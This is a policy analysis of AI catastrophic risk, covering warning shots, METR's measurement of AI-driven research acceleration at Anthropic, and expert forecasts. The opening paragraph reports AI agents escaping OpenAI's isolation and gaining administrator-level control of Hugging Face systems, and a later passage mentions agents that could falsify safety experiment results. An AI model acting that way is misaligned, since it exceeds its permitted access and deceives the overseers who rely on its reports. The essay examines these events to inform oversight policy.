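The Hugging Face case would look worse in such an analysis than its limited harm suggests. The agents got past OpenAI's isolation, OpenAI's staff did not act fully on earlier alerts, and Hugging Face's defences did not stop the agents from gaining administrator-level control of part of its systems. The harm seems to have stayed small largely because the agents were looking for help with a test. Attackers who wanted to cause damage could have done far more with the same access.

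### Warning shots and political force

A warning shot is an event that makes a future danger vivid to politicians and the public. An event's effect on politics can be very different from the effect it should have on a risk estimate. The incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant came closer to disaster than most events the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied, but it is little known outside the industry.

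The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The United States overhauled its nuclear regulation, but no new treaty followed, partly because the harm stayed within one country and American regulators could fix the problems themselves. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster spread across Europe, and within five months governments agreed on two binding conventions, one on early warning of accidents and one on assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, with the Soviet Union as a member and staff who could draft the texts.

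Chernobyl was weaker evidence about Western reactors than its political effect might suggest, because Western countries did not use the Soviet design for power stations. But it was strong evidence that countries had no duty to warn their neighbours of an accident, a gap that one of the conventions filled. The Fukushima accident in 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

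An event can also have a large political effect without causing large-scale harm. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended without nuclear war, and within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Governments had already begun negotiating through the United Nations, and industry was developing substitutes for the chemicals responsible.

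In these cases, agreement was easier when the danger crossed borders, its cause was clear, and governments had a body that could act and a remedy to adopt. These are a few famous events, so they can suggest which conditions help, but not how often a warning shot leads to an agreement.

The summer 2026 incidents had an unusually clear cause because developers and testers themselves identified the models involved. The incidents did little harm but still had some political effect. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, people in the industry were pressing the company to publish more (Forlini, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). In a letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked the AI minister whether reporting requirements were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).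 OpenAI said it also paused some internal work on Astra until it met stricter security requirements.

The Hugging Face break-in was politically powerful because it had a named victim and a dramatic story. AISI's replays in October had neither, but they are better evidence about the models' behaviour, because the researchers could change one thing at a time and see whether the attack continued. A minister may reasonably use the attention after an incident to pass a measure that was already justified. That attention is not a reason to raise the risk estimate, though a near miss that gets no publicity may be a strong one.

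## How fast AI is speeding up its own development

Tests and incidents provide evidence about existing models. Developers can build more dangerous models sooner if they can improve current ones faster, and AI systems now do part of that work. If this use of AI shortens the time between generations of models, governments have less time to notice a danger and act, so the risk is greater even if current models are no more dangerous than before.

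If AI progress speeds up, a law or defence that would have been ready in time at the old pace may come too late. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "adaptation lag" and estimates that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. It also warns that advances inside companies could surprise governments, because the British and American testing institutes at the time assessed models only before public release.

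### From automated research to higher risk

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then do more of the development work or do it better. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines the most extreme form, in which years of advances take months or less. Its 22 authors include academics and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software, such as better algorithms and training data, because a developer can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

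The argument is that as AI gets better at research, it adds the equivalent of more researchers. This extra labour produces better models sooner, and those models add still more labour. Faster progress would then raise the risk, because dangerous abilities would arrive before defences and rules are ready.

The bottleneck objection is that more labour won't necessarily lead to faster progress. Researchers have to test their ideas in experiments, which need computing power, and a large training run can take three months or more regardless of how many researchers there are. Tasks that are hard to automate also limit the overall speedup. If AI does nine-tenths of the work on a 100-day project 20 times faster and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the project takes 14.5 days, which is about seven times faster. If AI speeds up only half the work by the same factor, the project takes 52.5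 days, which is less than twice as fast.

Diminishing returns could also weaken the loop with each repetition, as easy improvements run out. Economists measure these returns with *r*, the number of times software quality eventually doubles when the research workforce doubles. Chan and colleagues use the model d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where *A* is software quality, *E* is research labour and *r* = λ/β. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

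Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. With average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The 17-month figure illustrates how strong the loop could be, but it is not a forecast. The calculation assumes full automation and no shortage of computing power or data, so it does not address the bottleneck objection. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for *r* also includes values below 1. And the estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from hardware.

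Faster progress does not necessarily mean more risk, because AI can speed up defences too. Chan and colleagues expect this to work better in cybersecurity than in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one by one. Automating research could also make loss of control more likely, even if bottlenecks keep the pace of progress steady. As people do less of the research, they lose chances to spot faults and the expertise to recognise them. Clymer and colleagues also warn that AI agents could falsify the results of safety experiments.

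### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement of the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

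The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR settled on "around twice" but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. An advance that would have taken 24 months at the old pace takes about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, 12 months at twice that pace and 8 months at three times. Even at 1.3 times the old pace, a government would have more than five months less to prepare.

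METR's estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and answers that testers can check. Much of AI research requires deciding which problems are worth working on and whether a surprising result is real. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that computing power for experiments also matters, and uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. On that model, AI would have to multiply research labour about 3.5 times to double the pace of software progress if research compute stayed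 fixed, but only 2 times if research compute also doubled. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute as its researchers became more productive, and that this expansion cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. If AI was the reason for the expansion, though, it was still an indirect cause of the rest.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's models made a one-off gain that OpenAI's had made earlier, with no speed-up from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers started training models to reason through problems step by step. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that this jump came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's made a similar one in late 2025. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI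 contributed in late 2025.

If the acceleration came from a one-off gain, progress should stay at its new, higher pace. If AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep rising as AI agents improve, and it should rise at other developers too. Another year of scores would help to settle which explanation is right, but a government that waits for them may lose time it needs to prepare.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the doubling as evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck objection, which holds that extra labour hardly helps unless computing power grows faster too. The doubling does not test the more moderate view that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson therefore sees strong evidence that fully automated AI research is nearer than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.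 That reading seems right, and even a single lasting doubling would matter to a government whose procedures have not sped up.

### What the companies' own figures measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks that researchers had given them without needing help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

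How much time an agent saves depends on how long its work takes to check as well as how often it succeeds. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher has to do the whole task after a failure. At a 23% success rate, using the agent saves an average of 11 minutes per task. At 46%, it saves 53 minutes, nearly five times as much. If checking took an hour and a half, the researcher would lose time by using the agent at either rate. OpenAI could make its figure much more useful by publishing the checking time alongside it.

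The success rate can also change because researchers give agents different tasks. It rises when researchers learn what agents are good at and assign them more of that work, even if the agents haven't improved, and it falls when researchers try more ambitious tasks. In an earlier post with the same title, from September, OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much as its measures of research activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks. It also said it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

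The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That publication also covers the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power.

AI's share of the work is closer to the first step of the argument than a success rate is, but it can rise without AI replacing any human work. If people complete 100 pieces of work and AI adds 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done, the AI share is 26% and the human workload has not changed. The measure also does not show whether the remaining 74% includes the tasks that delay everything else.

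The share of code that AI writes is even weaker evidence. At Anthropic, it rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In July, METR (2026) noted that more code does not necessarily mean more research, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or researchers may ask for programs of little value.

Staff surveys have a worse record. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer with AI than without it, but believed it had made them faster (cited in METR, 2025). Today's tools are far better, but the trial still shows how badly people can judge their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion but found the supporting survey too small and too coarse to show much, and Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

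Even an accurate survey would be hard to convert into a pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress takes roughly a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work. Part of the progress comes from computing power, so doubling the total requires software to improve two to three times faster. If experiments matter as much as labour, the labour speed-up has to be the square of that, which is four to nine times. It has to be slightly higher still because ideas get harder to find. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required speed-up at only about five times, and disputes an Anthropic estimate that implied about 40. A survey that found a fivefold speed-up could therefore mean that progress had doubled or that it had barely changed, depending on which estimate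 is used.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But whether such a bottleneck exists is the central point in dispute, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's conclusion.

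Officials who cannot see the evidence have to judge how far to trust METR. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer there. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. But METR has repeatedly published conclusions inconvenient for Anthropic. Its judgement deserves considerable weight, but less than it would if the data were published with it, because outsiders cannot check whether another interpretation fits the data as well.

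A government need not accept this position. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the redacted material from competitors, but that reason is much weaker for officials who can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report also differed on the size of the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

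A twofold speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

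On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

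### Whether an expected change counts

Whether a government should count an expected change depends on the period its risk estimate covers. An assessment of the next five years has to include the models developers will build in that time. If officials now have good reason to expect faster progress, they should raise their five-year estimate today, but their assessment of the models in use this month should not change. Acuteness depends on how little time remains, so judging it always involves expectations.

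Officials risk counting the same speed-up twice, once when they predict it and again when it happens. Suppose they put the five-year risk of a catastrophe at 1% if the pace of progress stays the same and 3% if it doubles, and they become 70% confident that it will double. Their overall estimate should then be 2.4%. If the pace does double, the estimate should rise to 3%, an increase of only 0.6 percentage points, because they had already counted most of the change. If the pace stays the same, the estimate should fall to 1%.

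The expectation can be tested only if that fall is a real possibility. Before relying on a declaration like Anthropic's, a government should ask by what date the company expects the change, what evidence it has, and what result would show that it was wrong. The government should also consider the company's motives. A company that is selling shares has a legal reason to disclose risks and a commercial reason to describe its progress as fast. One that would face new duties on reaching a threshold has a reason to stay just below it. Officials could record expected and observed acceleration separately, so that later readers can tell which one a decision rested on.

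### What governments could require companies to report

Chan and colleagues find two gaps in mandatory reporting, citing laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. Some rules do not adequately cover AI that a company uses only for its own research, and others do not specify which indicators companies must report. The European Commission's power to demand documents is of limited use here unless officials know what to ask for and companies record it in a comparable form.

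The following figures, based largely on what Chan and colleagues propose, would each test a particular step in the argument.

| Figure | What it would help officials judge | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a fixed set of research tasks that AI completes unaided, with human checking time | How much research labour AI adds | The tasks may become too easy or stop resembling real research |
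| Computing power for experiments, for AI agents doing research, and for training | Whether AI or extra hardware is driving progress | Companies may sort the same work into different categories |
| Time that projects spend waiting for experiments, training runs or human decisions | Whether bottlenecks are getting worse | Staff may start other work while they wait, which hides the delay |
| Computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability | How fast software is improving | A fixed level misses abilities that older models lacked |
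| Date and test scores of each model when research staff first use it | How long a new ability exists before outsiders learn of it | Companies may release improvements gradually, with no clear first date |
| Incidents involving internal agents, and who reviews their work | Whether oversight is weakening | Better detection raises the count |

The waiting times would be especially valuable because they bear directly on the bottleneck objection, and there is little public evidence about it. They would also reveal little about a company's methods. A regulator could learn, for example, that projects spend 60% of their time waiting for computing power without learning what the experiments were.

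Companies have begun to suggest shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the trend in the company's pretraining loss after OpenAI's chief scientist had done the same. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss is better. It is a useful common measure, but it does not reflect the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the recent jumps, a regulator who watched only pretraining loss could have missed them. Kaplan says a complete system for limiting the pace of development would have to make up for this and two other drawbacks.

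Outsiders also need to check the figures. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk assessors have. But midway through an assessment involving METR, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, which suggests that access alone is not enough. A law could stop companies from narrowing audits in this way and entitle auditors to give the government their full findings, even when the public sees a redacted version.

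## Expert forecasts of catastrophe

Capability tests, breach reports and measures of research speed each cover part of the risk. Governments often ask experts for an overall estimate, and then have to decide what it means when those estimates change.

An expert's forecast adds to the other evidence only if the expert knows something that officials do not, or is better at judging what the evidence they share implies. When an expert raises an estimate of the risk from 2% to 5%, officials should therefore ask why before revising their own view.

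### Forecasts tied to a test result

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The Institute then asked how this would change if AI reached particular skills by early 2026. The experts' median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

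The Institute asked about safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies kept frontier models closed and hardened them against misuse, and if the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. The 0.4% should be compared with this 1.25%, not with the 1.5% from the other scenario. The experts therefore expected the measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The condition that frontier models stay closed is not met today, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

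Most participants expected AI to reach the virology skill after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. An official who trusted the experts could have raised the yearly estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% that month without consulting anyone again. An official who had only the 0.3% figure would not have known that o3's result mattered.

Conditional forecasts also help officials compare policies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that an estimated 20% chance of some event gives a decision-maker little information about whether a particular action would change that chance. The biology experts' answers with and without safeguards give some indication of how much safeguards would change the risk.

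A later survey casts doubt on the 1.5%. After o3 had met the condition, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median was still 0.3%. The two groups were made up of different people, some in the later group may not have known about o3's result, and developers had added safeguards in the meantime. The experts in the first study may also have imagined an AI system that was as useful in the laboratory as on the test. If so, o3 met the condition without creating the danger they had in mind, and the test was a poor indicator of that danger.

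Parry and colleagues used a more practical condition, the result of a randomised trial in which AI did not significantly help laboratory novices. Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI succeeded in a repeat of the trial with newer models, compared with 5% of those without. That result would be a big surprise, because they expected a success rate of about 7% in a 2026 repeat.

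Forecasters underestimated AI on the virology test and overestimated it in the laboratory, so officials cannot correct such errors by always adjusting expert estimates in the same direction.

The Institute also runs a regular panel on AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The scenarios include a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

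| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An official can combine these figures with new evidence about the pace of progress. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities and the rapid one had a 25% chance, the risk by 2050 would be 2%. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the same figure as the panel's overall estimate. If new evidence led the official to raise the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the estimated risk would rise to 3%.

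### The 2022 tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody could soon embarrass them by scoring a forecast for 2100. In support, it reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Sceptics faced the same temptation, since they also knew that nobody could check their long-range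 forecasts soon.

Some of the short-range questions now have answers. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four on AI progress. Both groups underestimated that progress, superforecasters more than experts. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%.

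The results on the four AI questions are a good reason to trust the experts more than the superforecasters on how fast AI advances. They would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent, but the questions are far from independent, because anyone who expected slow progress was likely to get all four wrong. The results do not show who is right about extinction, which also depends on what happens after AI becomes very capable. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate participants did not have consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk.

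In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Governments could use such questions, since an answer that would change both groups' minds is much more informative than a restatement of either group's estimate.

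### Whether the estimates are reliable enough to use

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not use estimates of existential risk from AI at all. They think a government that restricts people's freedom should be able to justify to them the probability it relies on, and that each way of justifying one fails for AI.

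Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that published estimates of the chance of extinction by AI are guesses. Insurers base their estimates on a reference class, a set of similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from physics and the record of small ones, but nobody has a tested theory of how AI development leads to loss of control. The remaining option is to trust forecasters because of their record, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

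The argument is strongest for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and forecasters can learn from past epidemics, laboratory accidents and cyberattacks. A forecast of 100,000 deaths from an epidemic therefore has a firmer basis than a forecast of human extinction, though AI's effect on either is new.

Their point about track records rests partly on a thought experiment. Two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that the other forecaster is better. Someone who rounds every one-in-a-million risk up to 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

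That number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions and only one question in 100 concerns a rare event. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. A government could therefore find out whether its forecasters exaggerate rare risks in general, but it would still have to assume that their skill applies to AI.

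Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform or destroy the world are more likely to study it. They set aside most reasons why the estimates might be too low, arguing that those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. But the tournament's participants underestimated AI progress, so the possibility that the estimates are too low deserves attention too.

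Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, only a less clear one. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Both positions depend on a view of what is likely. Similarly, suppose a measure is worth its cost if the risk is 5% but not if it is 0.1%. A government that rejects the measure on cost grounds is acting as if the risk were closer to 0.1%, even if no official has written down a number.

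This reply shows that governments cannot avoid making a judgement, but it does not make the published estimates more accurate. Hickman's other proposal is more useful in practice. Forecasters would say in advance how much a particular event would change their estimates, so that others could hold them to it.

Stating in advance how evidence would change an estimate also exposes inconsistencies, including one in Hickman's own example. An imagined sceptic puts the existential risk at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If that attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk estimate to one in 1,000. But a 1% chance of a one-in-1,000 risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's figure, so at least one of the three numbers has to change.

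In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, with the remainder counted as ignorance. An expert who says 25% might have substantial evidence on both sides, split 25 to 75. Another might have almost no evidence, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, and would also say 25% if they counted only the evidence they had. A government that heard only "25%" from both would not know that more research could greatly change the second expert's estimate.

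Officials can accept much of the objection and still use forecasts. They should give little weight to the exact percentage for extinction and more to forecasts that people will be able to check against what happens. For example, the median expert in the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event occurs, the panel thinks it is as likely as not to come by 2035, so forecasts of this kind could build a track record soon enough to be useful.

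### Warnings from inside AI companies

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned to raise the alarm. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the British prime minister faced questions about AI in Parliament, and that a former minister called for a new treaty after the warnings.

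The best reason to listen to people inside the companies is that they see models and research that outsiders cannot. Company leaders also have a fairly good recent record on the pace of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress over the previous 18 months, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. Developments that the leaders predicted for the next six months typically took six to 18 months.

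That record supports only part of Hubinger's warning. According to Gaydio, Hubinger considered the risk from present models low but worried about AI that builds a smarter version of itself, which "is happening faster than we thought". METR's assessment of Anthropic two months later supported the claim that progress had sped up. Neither that assessment nor the leaders' record shows whether faster progress would lead to extinction.

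Selection can also skew expert forecasts, because people who fear AI are more likely to take jobs making it safe, and the most worried of them are probably the most likely to speak out. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said that senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones. Senior staff may know more, but a company founded out of concern about AI may also promote people who share that concern.

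Critics suspect a commercial motive. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and investors may think a frightening product is a powerful one. Strict rules could also protect large companies from new competitors. But warnings of extinction might equally deter investors or lead to rules that the company does not want, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that many people saw Hubinger's post as a blunder. Motives alone cannot show whether the warning is true, so officials should concentrate on the parts they can check. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that AI far more capable than humans acts as people intend. A government could ask the company what it has in place of such a plan.

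Even if Hubinger's 10% estimate is right, it is weak evidence that the risk has recently risen. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, had already estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction. Hubinger might also have given the same answer two years earlier, so officials would need his estimate from that time to know whether his view had changed.

Governments should also check the original wording of forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute described this as a 25% chance of human extinction, which is a much narrower and more severe outcome.

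### Changes of mind and changes of panel

Suppose a panel has 60 members who put the risk at 1% and 40 who put it at 10%. The median is 1%. If the organisers replace 20 members of the larger group with people who say 10%, the median rises to 10% although nobody has changed their mind. The mean rises only from 4.6% to 6.4%. Similarly, the average estimate inside a company falls if the most worried employees resign.

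The clearest way to detect a change of mind is to ask the same people the same question twice. For the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI would be by 2040, then answered again nine months later. They used a scale on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

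This rise cannot have come from a change in who was asked, but it is small, and it concerns AI's importance rather than its danger. More than half of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The survey also covered when AI will outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates can show a change only if the Institute compares them with earlier answers from the same people.

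A panel whose forecasts are stable can also consistently expect progress later than it happens. The experts predicted that, by the end of 2026, the best AI system would complete software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a system at 3.1 hours.

Comparing forecasts from different panels can be misleading. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. The 2026 panel's figures were 0.3% and 2%. The Institute asked different experts in 2026, so the lower figures don't show that experts now consider AI less dangerous. The 2030 forecasts also cover different lengths of time. The earlier one covered about eight years and the later one four and a half, so the average yearly risk was about 50% higher in the later forecast.

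The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the choice of who answers it. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for when AI would outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. They also report that framing the same question differently can move such dates by 10 to 15 years. Organisers should therefore keep the wording fixed. If they have to change it, they should put both versions to the same people once.

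Changes in forecasts can also be harder to interpret because of what forecasters learn between surveys. Before the second biology survey, Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters both the trial results and one another's estimates. The estimates became much closer together, but some forecasters may have moved towards the group rather than responded to the trial. Showing half of them only the trial results would have helped to separate the two effects.

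AI forecasters can avoid some of these problems. In September 2026 the Institute launched a public dashboard on which several frontier models estimate catastrophic risks in near real time. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to find out how well they handle conditional ones. The dashboard's estimates could also jump when its operators replace a model, as a human panel's can when its members change. But the operators can give the old and new models the same news and see whether the old one changes its estimate too, which they can't do with panel members who have left.

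## How strong the evidence must be to justify a change of policy

Whether policy should change depends on what a measure costs, how much of the risk it removes and whether a government can undo it, as well as on whether the risk has changed. A minister who considers only whether the risk has changed may adopt an expensive measure because the risk has doubled, although the risk is still too small to justify the expense. The minister may also keep a bad policy for years because nobody has reported any change in the risk.

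### The break-even rule

Economists judge a security measure by comparing its cost with its expected benefit, which Nieman Watchdog gives as the probability of a successful attack, times the losses it would cause, times the reduction in risk. The same formula works for an AI catastrophe. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that the measure removes, and *C* the measure's cost, with *p* and *C* covering the same period. The expected benefit is *p* × *r* × *L*, so the measure pays for itself when

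*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

A measure's break-even probability is its cost divided by the product of the size of the loss and the share of the risk it removes. For example, a measure that costs $1 billion and removes 20% of the risk of a $1 trillion loss breaks even if the probability of that loss is $1 billion / (0.2 × $1 trillion), or 0.5%.

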